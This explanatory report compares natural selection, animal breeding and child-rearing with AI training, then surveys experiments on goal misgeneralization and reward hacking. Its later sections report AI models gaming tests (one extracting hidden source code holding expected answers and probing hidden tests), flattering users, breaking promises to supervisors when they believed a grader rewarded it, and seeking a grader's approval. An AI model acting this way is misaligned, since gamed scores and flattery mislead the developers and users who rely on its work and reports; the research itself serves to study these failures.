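A broiler chicken's drive to eat helps it put on meat quickly, but it conflicts with the breeder's need to keep parent birds healthy. Breeders know this and mostly manage it by rationing feed, because selecting for a smaller appetite would sacrifice some growth.

Breeding also leaves many old wants in place. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes an experiment that selected red junglefowl, the ancestors of domestic chickens, for less fear of humans. The birds became calmer, explored less and tolerated one another better, but they were still just as motivated to perch and bathe in dust. Domestic pigs still want to build nests, although a farmer may have no use for the nests. In these cases, the wants that don't serve the breeder are older than the breeding.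 Selection made some behaviours easier or harder to trigger without removing the others.

### Breeding as a comparison for AI training

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) partly in response to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. In it, he calls natural selection "a relatively weak analogy" for training an AI system, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks that animal breeding is a better analogy and that it suggests "a different and much more tentative conclusion" than Yudkowsky's.

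Christiano imagines breeding people for friendliness and corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction). He thinks the resulting people would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly fail only far beyond current human abilities.

Christiano's claim is a guess about an experiment nobody has run, and he says he states his disagreements mostly without argument. The foxes give the claim some support, since strict selection made most of them eager for human contact. They give weaker support to the part about corrigibility, because a fox that likes people may still resist when people try to stop it from doing something.

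Christiano also accepts a good deal of Yudkowsky's case. He agrees that training a system to maximize a reward does not generally make it want the reward. He adds that a capable enough system could perform well in training with any of a wide range of motives, because doing so would help it keep its influence over the world.

Other defenders of the comparison argue that dogs should be judged by how well they suit people, not by how well they spread their genes, because people chose the surroundings in which dogs lived and what to reward there. By that standard, dogs have turned out well. Many modern breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked, and most of those that do were bred for aggression. Breeders have even produced dogs small enough to sit in a teacup, which would never have survived in the wild. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a dog cares about spreading its genes or an AI system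 cares about its reward, as long as each behaves as people wanted.

The same defenders admit that a dog's psychology might not be safe in something much cleverer than a dog. Superintelligent dogs might create better owners, who loved them and played with them more than any human could. They might then ignore people, alter them by force or kill them while building a world for themselves and these owners. A dog that valued only affectionate company would have no reason to avoid this, unlike one that valued its owner's welfare, yet the two would behave alike as long as humans were the best company available.

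The defenders answer that nobody would breed dogs to that level in one step, so breeders would have many generations to select for a deeper concern for people as the dogs became more intelligent. This resembles Christiano's programme, and it works only if the breeders can distinguish concern for people from a liking for their company at each stage.

### What breeders can see and correct

Critics of the comparison doubt that selection controls anything the selector does not check. Their example is the tiger's coat. Deer see orange and green as much the same colour, and they escape from the tigers they notice, so they favour tigers that blend into the forest to a deer's eye. The resulting coat looks bright orange to humans. Similarly, a breeder who checks only some of an animal's traits may be surprised by the others.

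Bulldogs and pugs, which critics also cite, are weaker examples. Breeders wanted flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe, but the problem is easy to hear. Once breeders noticed it, they could have selected for longer muzzles, and many preferred to keep the look. Muir faced an equally obvious problem, dead hens, and solved it within a few generations by changing what he selected for.

Motives are harder to check because breeders can infer them only from what a dog does with the choices it has, and no dog has had the choice of replacing its owner. Breeders could narrow down the possible motives by breeding from dogs that leave a sick owner in peace when they would rather climb onto the bed. Even then, they might only be selecting dogs that are less keen on company or more sensitive to tone of voice.

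Breeders can trust their tests more than AI developers can. A fox doesn't know that its behaviour in the test decides whether it will breed, so it cannot act tame in order to have pups. An AI system that understood its training could behave well in order to influence the outcome, and rewarding its good behaviour would not reveal whether it had that motive or another.

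## How natural selection differs from training a neural network

A breeder can decide which foxes have pups but cannot adjust the connections in a fox's brain. Training a neural network is closer to adjusting those connections. A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The output also depends on the network's weights, which are numbers used in the calculation, and training changes these numbers directly.

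Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent. A program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that rises as the outputs get further from the desired ones. For each weight, the program works out whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in that direction. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, which starts at 1. When the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the network outputs 2, and its loss, the square of the error, is 16. A larger weight would reduce the loss, so the program raises the weight to, say, 1.8. The network now outputs 3.6, and its loss is 5.76. Developers of language models repeat such steps over enormous amounts of text, then usually add reinforcement learning, rewarding the answers they prefer.

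Natural selection involves no such calculation, but both processes favour whatever works, and neither requires anyone to write goals into what it produces. The argument from evolution relies on this resemblance, so it is weaker the more the differences matter.

### A genome and a set of weights

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, divides every learner into three levels in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023).

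| Level | In a person | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of brain cells | Numbers computed from the current input |

Natural selection changes the genome, which is at the top level, while gradient descent changes the weights, which are at the middle level. A person's particular knowledge, habits and wants are also mostly at the middle level, and each generation has to learn them again.

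Steven Byrnes drew a similar comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Byrnes compares the genome to the code for a learning system, such as one that learns to play the video game Pac-Man. A person's lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and the adult corresponds to the trained system. Evolution corresponds to the programmers who wrote the code.

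Developers could instead imitate evolution by having an automatic search design a learning method that nobody understands. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely. Automatic search works best for programs that are very complicated but take little computing power to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning method can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, but it rests on a few simple principles that people can work out for themselves.

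If Pope and Byrnes are right, AI training resembles within-lifetime learning more than natural selection. Pope describes ancient and modern people as separate training runs of the same kind of system on different data. A woman who grew up in Lagos, for example, learned what she wants there, not in the ancestral environment. Pope concludes that the usual argument misreads human history by treating the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, the period when a trained system is in use. He would expect two separate training runs to differ more than a single trained system does when its inputs change.

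Pope explains the taste for ice cream in the same way. Someone tries it, her inherited reward circuits respond, and she becomes keener to find more. He thinks the only lesson for a single training process is that learners tend to repeat what earned them a reward, so developers should avoid rewarding bad behaviour. He admits this is not easy, because the reward often comes from another trained network that its makers do not fully understand.

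### What within-lifetime learning implies

This comparison treats the brain's reward signal, rather than fitness, as the target. People still acquire added goals under it, coming to want ice cream, friends and football for their own sake.

The comparison also provides a new example of an omitted target. Brains learn partly by predicting what they will see next, but Pope points out that people don't sit in dark rooms to make their predictions come true. In a later edit he conceded that he had overstated this, since people may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings. He still thinks they rarely care much about accurate visual prediction for its own sake, and he takes this as evidence that training a system to predict doesn't by itself make it want to predict. Although he rejects evolution as evidence about AI goals, he finds the same gap in human learning between what a process optimizes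 and what the learner wants.

Bringing up a child is a more hopeful example, because children can learn the goals their parents intend. If parents praise a boy for admitting that he broke a window, he might come to value honesty, praise or staying out of trouble, and any of these could lead him to confess next time. Many children do grow up to value honesty for its own sake. But parents work with a brain that already responds to affection and approval, whereas Byrnes expects AI programmers to ignore most of the brain's reward system and write their own reward functions, starting with whatever is easy. He doesn't know whether that would be safer than an evolution-like search, and he expects very difficult problems with goals either way. Pope claims only that within-lifetime learning is more informative than evolution, which he considers a very low bar.

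Ancient and modern people are separate training runs, but that is not obviously reassuring, because developers also train new systems on new data. If two runs of the same learner can end up wanting such different things, good behaviour by one model is weaker evidence about the next. Training and deployment are also harder to separate if a system keeps learning while people use it. Byrnes finds it very plausible that AGI will work this way, as people do when they revise their ideas while solving a problem.

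### The speed of learning and of selection

Brains learn much faster than selection changes genes. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion brain updates for every step of selection. He argues that in other animals, what each generation learns is lost when it dies. If human culture passes on even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

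This would explain why contraception and sweeteners arrived too quickly for selection to respond. Pope argues that developers could reproduce the conditions only by doing three strange things: creating an inner learner whose training signal left out what they wanted, giving it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process, and then never intervening.

Some critics doubt Pope's account of human history. Other animals also learn by imitating their parents, so humans were not the first to pass on what they had learned. The decisive change may have been the appearance of particular ideas, such as making fire or trading, and nobody knows enough about that change to rule out a similar one in AI. Other critics think Pope's conditions are stricter than necessary. They argue that an inner learner need not be deliberate, or a billion times stronger than the process supervising it,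 if it can find new options faster than its supervisors can judge them.

None of this determines which goals the learner acquires. A fast learner with a stray goal will sooner reach situations where that goal does harm, but its speed doesn't cause it to acquire that goal or fail to acquire the intended one.

### What a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, calls this a narrow bottleneck because everything that selection contributed to the brain had to fit into the genome, much of which is repetitive and does nothing. A comment under *The heritability of human values* estimates that people have about 25,000 genes and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells. Even if every letter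 of the genome described the brain, there would be only one bit for about every 17,000 synapses.

Gradient descent can store much more information in a network's weights than natural selection can store in a genome. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the human genome. Gradient descent can adjust all of these weights after each batch of text, while Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that selection among human ancestors could yield a handful of bits of information per generation.

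The genome's small size is one reason to expect crude wants, and another is that genes cannot easily connect rewards to ideas. The discussion of *The heritability of human values* quotes an argument that genes cannot make people afraid of death by detecting when they think about it. Each brain learns its own concept of death, probably in an unpredictable place. In people born blind, for example, regions that usually handle sight take on other functions. The nerves of the eye and tongue are in predictable places, so genes can connect them to rewards much more easily. This fits the evidence that wants attach to cues.

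This argument may underestimate what genes can do. They might specify a rough template, such as a few features of a face, and connect a reward to whichever brain cells learn to respond to it most strongly. Genes might also work through bodily states such as hunger and fear, which guided animals long before any brain had abstract concepts. A concept learned later, such as an armed stranger, can become frightening because it predicts the older bodily response. These mechanisms could give animals desires about food, danger and perhaps family. It is hard to see how they would work for inclusive fitness, which has no particular appearance and produces no bodily feeling.

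### Concepts for a want to attach to

According to Pope, selection could not have made ancestral people want inclusive fitness because they had no concept of it. People acquired the concept only after selection had shaped their rewards. He compares expecting those rewards to make people value fitness to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by changing only the shape of its body at takeoff, without knowing where the airport is.

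This explains the omitted target well, but it is irrelevant to added goals, because people could like sugar for its own sake whether or not their ancestors understood reproduction.

Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, which is the main reason it did not become one of their goals. Language models, by contrast, learn from text in which people describe, defend and argue about what they want. By the time developers begin rewarding a model's answers, it can already have a fairly detailed concept of what they intend. The absence of fitness from human goals is therefore poor evidence that a language model will give the intended goal no weight.

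Understanding a goal is still different from having it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a person can learn to predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. They compare a language model to a person shut in a box with trillions of examples of conversation between two aliens, who have less in common with that person than with a jellyfish. After enough practice, the person could predict what the aliens say about betraying a friend without sharing their feelings about it.

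The text that describes human intentions also describes ratings, tests and rewards, any of which might become a model's goal instead. A language model's wider knowledge allows training to give the intended goal some weight, but it also means there are many more unintended goals that training could reinforce.

### Whether a narrow channel made people kinder

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the genome's limits helped lead some people to care about honesty for its own sake, and that AI training lacks this advantage. Human ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends, and an easy way for genes to create that impression was to build people who really were good friends. Genes could not encode a complete guide to lying, and people had to seem honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. A network trained by gradient descent can store huge numbers of separate conversational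 patterns, so this shortcut is less necessary.

Suppose a creature meets 1,000 kinds of situation, and lying gives a better result than honesty in 50 of them. The single rule "Always be honest" gives the best result in the other 950, but getting the best result every time takes that rule and 50 exceptions. A creature with room for only ten rules could learn that rule and nine exceptions, so it would tell the truth in 991 situations. With room for a million rules, it could learn all 50 exceptions.

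The narrow channel did not make evolved creatures kind in general. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that lions routinely kill other lions' cubs to have more of their own. Pope also sees no particular reason why selection should favour simpler solutions than gradient descent, which he says already has a strong bias towards simple ones. If someone trained one network by each method, he would have no strong expectation about which would learn the simpler function. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some bias towards simplicity, but think it searches a far wider range of solutions than selection does.

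A large network has room to learn more detailed goals than any genome could specify, and the effect of that extra room depends on what training rewards. If dishonest answers keep earning reward in 50 situations, the network can learn to be dishonest in all 50. If developers penalize dishonesty in those situations too, it can learn what they want in greater detail. The extra room can therefore reduce or worsen both the problem of added goals and the problem of the omitted target.

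### What developers can see and correct

If a boy decides at twelve to become a celibate monk, natural selection doesn't change his mind. At most, genes that made his decision more likely will be slightly rarer in the next generation. Developers, like breeders, can change what they reward when they dislike the result, even in the middle of training.

Developers can also choose the training examples. Pope argues that a system is easiest to train towards goals that many people have already pursued in its data. That data includes many examples of people acting on human values, but almost none of someone making a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to its cells, a task Yudkowsky uses to illustrate the difficulty of alignment. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* complains that her opponent will not allow "We train for X and get X" as a step in any plan. She thinks this refusal contradicts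 experience, since developers train systems for very specific tasks.

If a developer suspected that the agent in the maze with only red doors was seeking redness, they could add blue doors and reward it for reaching those. Ancestral life offered few such comparisons, because nobody was deliberately separating sweetness from calories. By adding such examples, developers can reduce the weight of a proxy and increase the weight of the target, which bears on both claims.

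They can do this only where they can recognise a good result. Suppose raters give a system 0.5 points for saying that it doesn't know something, 1 point for an invented answer they believe, and 0 for one they catch. If they catch 80 per cent of invented answers about geography, an invented answer scores 0.2 points on average, and training discourages inventing. If they catch only 20 per cent of those about obscure points of law, the average is 0.8 points, and training encourages it. The system might learn to be truthful only on subjects where raters can check its answers.

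Optimists reply that people could give useful feedback on plans they could never have devised, provided they can tell what the plans would lead to. For example, someone who has no idea how to make a deadly virus can still object to a plan for making one. People could not correct a plan this way if its results were hidden or if nobody had time to study it.

### Reward and intention

Natural selection has no intended goal apart from what it rewards. Developers do have an intended goal, and their training signal may express it badly, so an AI system can have the goal that training rewarded but not the one its developers wanted.

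Suppose developers want a medical chatbot to leave patients well informed, and train it on patients' ratings. The table shows three goals it might acquire.

| What the chatbot wants for its own sake | Closest human case | Wants what training rewarded | Wants what developers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ratings | A person who wants gene copies | Yes | No |
| Patients who feel reassured | A person who wants sweetness | No | No |
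| Patients who are well informed | None, since selection intended nothing | No | Yes |

The chatbot that wants high ratings values its training target itself, which is the kind of goal that humans did not evolve. It might flatter its patients or find a way to enter the ratings itself. The chatbot that wants patients to be well informed does not value the ratings it was trained on, and it is the one the developers hoped for.

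In AI, omitting the target can therefore be a failure or a success, depending on whether the target is the intended goal or the reward. If people wanted only copies of their genes, there would arguably be more reason to worry about AI, because that would suggest that training produces systems devoted to their reward. People's indifference to gene copies makes such devotion look somewhat less likely. It provides little evidence about whether a system will learn the intended goal, which has no counterpart in evolution.

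Added goals don't have this ambiguity. The chatbot that wants patients to feel reassured has an added goal by either standard, and it will mislead a patient whenever the truth is alarming. The human liking for sweetness is still a fair example of how such a goal can arise.

### A weak and a strong conclusion

The claim that a trained AI system's goals can differ from what its training rewarded or its makers intended is weaker than the claim that they will differ, and badly enough to cause a disaster. A single example can support the weaker claim, and the human desires for sweetness and sex are good examples despite all the differences between selection and training. The stronger claim is about how often goals differ and by how much, so it depends much more on how similar selection and training are.

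The weak conclusion also has support that does not depend on evolution. Training constrains a system's behaviour in the situations it covers, and many goals can produce the same behaviour there, as they did in the world of sugar and water. Someone who accepts this already has a reason to worry about AI goals, and the fact that people want things other than gene copies may not strengthen it. The human case might help to persuade someone who expects training to produce the simplest goal that fits, and expects that goal to be the intended one, but it is a weak counterexample because a concern for fitness would not have been simple for a brain that had no concept of fitness.

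Pope goes further, saying that the mismatch between human values and inclusive fitness "provides no evidence" that AI systems will be misaligned with human values. Critics object that if people had consciously pursued fitness above all, it would be strange to have the same expectations about AI. An observation is evidence if it is more likely on one view than on another. Someone might give equal odds to the view that optimizers usually instil their targets and the view that they usually don't. If people were 99 per cent likely not to value fitness on the second view, but only 20 per cent likely on the first, the observation raises the second view's probability from 50 to 83 per cent. Pope's explanation is that our ancestors had no concept of fitness. If that made the observation 90 per cent likely even on the first view, the second view's probability rises only to 52 per cent. These figures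 are invented, but they show how Pope's explanation can make the evidence very weak without reducing it to zero.

The strong conclusion also holds only if a system reaches situations where its stray goals do serious damage. Most other species have wants that still serve their fitness fairly well, partly because those species have not transformed their surroundings. People keep thinking of new ideas, selecting the ones that work and building on them. A taste for beautiful views once led people up hills, and some now satisfy it with video games. An AI system that developed ideas this way without supervision would also keep creating situations that its training had not covered.

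Optimists answer that people could stay involved in each step and say what they want as new options appear. They add that a motive such as obedience or helpfulness might survive the changes, or that developers might inspect a network's internal workings and strengthen the goal they want, which selection could not do. Pessimists expect that people will eventually build systems that work without human involvement, and they doubt that a motive will keep its original meaning as a system's ideas change. No deliberately installed goal has gone through such a process before.

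Human attitudes to violence tell us more about learned goals than the fact that people don't pursue fitness. People who attacked others at random were presumably often killed in retaliation or lost their place in the group, and most people today are strongly averse to killing. But a few people barely have this aversion, and strong incentives can overcome it in others. It also seems weaker for methods unlike those available to our ancestors, so someone who could not kill with a rock might be able to kill with a drone. If an AI system's training against harming people carried over about as well, the system would usually refuse to hurt anyone in familiar ways, but would be less reliable when it found a way to hurt people that its training had not covered.

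## Experiments on the goals of trained networks

Researchers can choose what a neural network is rewarded for in training, then put it in an environment where the rewarded thing no longer appears with the things that usually accompany it, and observe which one the network pursues. Nobody can do the equivalent for humans, which would mean rerunning evolution with sweetness and calories separated to see what people would then want.

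### Coins, keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported what they describe as the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. This is their term for when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for.

One of their agents played CoinRun, a video game in which it started each level on the left, had to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The goal of reaching the coin and the goal of going right had earned the same reward in training, as in the world of sugar and water.

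The agent's run past the coin is evidence of an added goal, and part of the evidence that the coin was omitted from its goals comes from inside the network. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

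They also built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor ran on through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin.

In CoinRun, the actor therefore seems to have added a proxy and omitted the target. It may have given the coin a small weight, though, because it got the coin more often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and suggests that this kind of advantage may come only from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

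Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent miss it far less often in new levels, and that doing so in more levels helped further. A similar change worked less well in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. The researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

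In another game, keys and chests, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests. Opening a chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys displayed in the corner of the screen.

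Suppose a training level has 3 keys and 10 chests. An agent that finds every key can open 3 chests, so the level is worth 3 × w_T + 3 × w_K, where w_T is its weight on chests and w_K its weight on keys. Only the sum of the weights matters here, as in the sugar example. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that cares only about chests stops after 3 keys, while one that also values keys collects all 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same numbers to define which levels distinguish the two goals and which mostly don't. Its proxy goal rewards both keys and chests, so it adds a proxy without omitting the target.

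That model fits the agent's behavior, because the agent still opened chests. It may have opened some only because they were in its path, since an agent carrying a key opens any chest it reaches. But an agent whose only goal was to hold keys would have avoided chests, because opening one uses up a key.

In CoinRun, going right took the agent to every coin during training, so the agent never had to notice the coins. In the game with keys and chests, collecting keys earned nothing unless the agent also went to a chest, so training could not leave chests out of its goals altogether. This suggests that a target can disappear from a learner's goals when pursuing the proxies together is enough to achieve it, as inclusive fitness may have disappeared from people's goals.

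### Shields, trees and unnecessary questions

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added examples from other kinds of systems. The last column of the table shows how this report's distinction applies to them.

| System | What its makers wanted | What it did in new conditions | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that gathers apples and uses shields against monsters | Apples, and no collisions with monsters | Went on collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and gathered fewer apples | Addition without omission |
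| Agent that chops trees, which regrow faster when more are left | Steady chopping | Cut down every tree | Omission of part of the target: later trees |
| Language model that asks for unknown values and then does a sum | The answer, with as few questions as possible | Asked "What's 6?" before adding 6 and 2, then answered correctly | Addition without omission |
| Agent that visits coloured spheres beside an expert guide | The spheres in the right order | Followed a guide that went in the wrong order | Addition with omission |

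The agent that collected shields had trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. Agents trained on 100-step games had also experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they generalized correctly. The tree-chopping agent kept learning as it acted, and after a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave some trees standing. In a version where a cleared forest could not regrow, the agent could never recover.

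The agent that followed the bad guide is the most troubling of the four. It lost points at each wrong sphere and could observe the loss, but it kept following the guide. Information about the reward was therefore not enough to change its behavior. People who learn about inclusive fitness and still eat for pleasure are similar, though they understand what they have learned, and the agent may not have understood what it observed.

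### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers train language models in several stages, and what a model learns to value in one stage may survive the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 maze agents. They trained every agent to seek one object, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them to seek a different object. They then gave each agent choices between pairs of objects that it had not faced in training. Agents trained in both stages still valued features of the first goal, even when the second stage had not rewarded those features.

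They explain the results with a simple model in which an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Training raises both until the rewarded object reaches a fixed value. Suppose this value is 2 and the agent learns about colours and shapes equally fast.

| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red crosses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After further training on red rings | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

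When the second stage begins, a red ring is already worth 1 because it is red. Training has to add only 1 more, split equally between red and ring. If the agent then chooses between a black cross and a black ring, it will prefer the cross, because the cross is worth 1 and the ring 0.5, even though its latest training rewarded rings and never crosses. The cross was once part of the target and is now an added goal. The ring has some weight, but less than it would have had if the agent had started with rings.

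The order of training matters less in practice than this example suggests. A version of the model that ignored the order predicted the agents' choices almost as well. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once and used only one type of network.

It is also hard to predict which feature will become the proxy. Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found that colour had more influence than shape on an agent that had learned to reach yellow lines in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.

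### Flattery and faulty rewards

In most of these experiments, training rewarded what the researchers wanted, but a chatbot's training may not. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and close relatives of that term. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two because a reward hacker scores well on its training reward, while their agents scored badly. A reward hacker may therefore have learned exactly the goal that training rewarded.

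Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is a common example of an added goal. A sycophantic model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, even though its developers may have intended truthful answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly.

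Such a model may or may not omit truth from its goals. Suppose it answers correctly when the user has expressed no opinion, but otherwise defers to the user's opinion. It then behaves like the mixed eater, who chooses oil over water but can also be tempted by sucralose. The model may give truth some weight but agreement more, or it may give truth no weight and have learned that users without an opinion are usually happiest with a correct answer. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would need questions on which a false answer pleased the user as much as a true one.

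Language models that act as agents, by writing code or using other software, have more ways to exploit a score. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) took simple grid games designed to test the safety of earlier agents and adapted them for language models. Reinforcement learning did not correct the models' failures. The paper concludes that these failures are inherent to training capable models on proxies, rather than the result of particular training choices.

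A large recent model behaved similarly on harder tasks. In June, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used its early submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests.

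| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, but their spread shows how much of the model's success on long tasks depended on breaking the rules. Passing the tests was evidently an added goal, or something that worked like one. The model may still have given some weight to doing the task properly, and cheated mainly where it could not find an honest solution. METR also cautions that a model's instructions can affect how often it cheats.

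A model that learns to exploit rewards may learn something broader than cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites work published by MacDiarmid and colleagues in November 2025 as evidence of this. According to its summary, training on open reward hacking made models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training, as the models came to treat the grader's approval as a target distinct from doing the task. Changing the training instructions to permit the exploit partly remedied this.

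Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that misbehaviour spread much less. They trained a small OpenAI model on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. On new tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent. But extreme misbehaviour on unrelated questions stayed near zero, and the model did only slightly worse in a test of harmful actions by agents. The model has 20 billion weights, so larger models may react differently.

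Khursheed and colleagues also gave some copies of the model a set of rules and preferences before the coding stage, including never gaming an evaluation and preferring six particular cheeses. These copies still learned to cheat at coding, but their preference for the cheeses mostly survived. On short writing tasks, they exploited the scoring about half as often as the original model did after the same coding stage. The coding stage had added a goal, or a habit, without removing all the earlier ones.

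### Models that pursue the grader's approval

A model that cheats might want to pass the test, to finish quickly or to please whoever scores it. Højmark and colleagues tested for the last motive by changing what models believed about the scoring. They wrote thousands of false documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Another learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

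The models were copies of OpenAI's o3 saved earlier and later in a stage of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve their abilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each model broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 40% | 24% |
| Later copy | 87% | 9% |

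The later copy mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded. A similar trend appeared on average over 14 coding evaluations of style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. In another OpenAI model, training in reward hacking raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please the grader, users or the leadership, and the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

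These results are the opposite of what the human case would suggest, because the later copy of o3 seemed to care about reward, or at least about the grader's approval. It had acquired the target set by its training signal, but approval was an added goal relative to what its developers intended. A language model can have a concept of its grader, whereas our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness.

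The experiment cannot show whether the model left out the intended goal. The grader's and the leadership's preferences always changed together, so the experiment measured only the difference between their influences on the model. Suppose the grader's preference influences the model with a strength of 3 and the leadership's with a strength of 1. When the two conflict, the net influence towards the grader is 2. The result would be the same if the grader's preference had a strength of 2 and the leadership's had none.

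It also does not show that the model pursued approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which treats approval as an end in itself, from an instrumental one, which seeks approval to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding further changes to itself. Both would follow the grader here, but they could behave differently once the grader no longer had power over them.

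### A want or only a habit

A trained network can act as if it had a goal without having one. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the behaviour fits some goal and the system could easily learn to do the intended task in the new setting. Their definition doesn't require the network to have a desire or to represent a goal internally. This is sensible for predicting failures, but the argument from evolution concerns creatures that choose actions for their expected results.

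A habit is tied to a cue, whereas a want can lead to new behaviour when the old behaviour stops working. The language model that produced the question "What's 6?" probably had a habit, since the questioner gave two values in all ten examples in its prompt. The CoinRun agent is harder to classify. It steered skilfully around obstacles in levels it had never seen, but it also ran on through the wall, which looks more like a fixed tendency to go right than a want to reach a particular place.

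Langosco and colleagues tried to measure whether agents in a small grid world were pursuing goals. They compared how well an agent's path fitted the assumption that it was trying to reach some square with how well it fitted a fixed set of reactions. The calculated probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 99.99 per cent for one that walked to where its goal used to be, and about 7 per cent for one that got stuck when it started from a new square. The calculation would be impractical in a complicated environment, and it uses only the agent's path as evidence.

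Consistent preferences are some evidence of wants. Brown and Young scored each object based on some of an agent's choices, then used the scores to predict its other choices. For about 90 per cent of pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often. But a collection of habits, each with its own strength, could produce the same consistency, just as a moth that flies towards the brighter of any two lamps has perfectly consistent preferences.

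The promise experiment is stronger evidence because the task stayed the same and only the model's beliefs about the grader changed. A habit of breaking promises would not respond to that change. Højmark and colleagues also describe Anthropic's work on the internal activity of its model Claude Fable 5. Interfering with the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training, so the representation evidently helped to produce that behaviour. These results do not rule out a learned rule of following whatever the grader is said to like, which would be hard to distinguish from a want.

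### Correcting what a network has learned

Developers, unlike natural selection, can try to correct an unintended goal. A few levels with a moved coin were largely enough to correct the CoinRun agent's goal. *CoinRun* reports that another agent came to pursue the coin correctly after further learning in the new levels, even though it received no reward information there.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the direction of a language model's weight updates changed much more in training runs where the model was learning to cheat than in clean runs. They therefore confined the updates to directions typical of clean runs. On mathematical problems, this delayed the cheating and better preserved the model's ability to do the task.

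The broadest evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent and test training methods against ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. A separate program scored each method on several benchmarks, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability. They measured success by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

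share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

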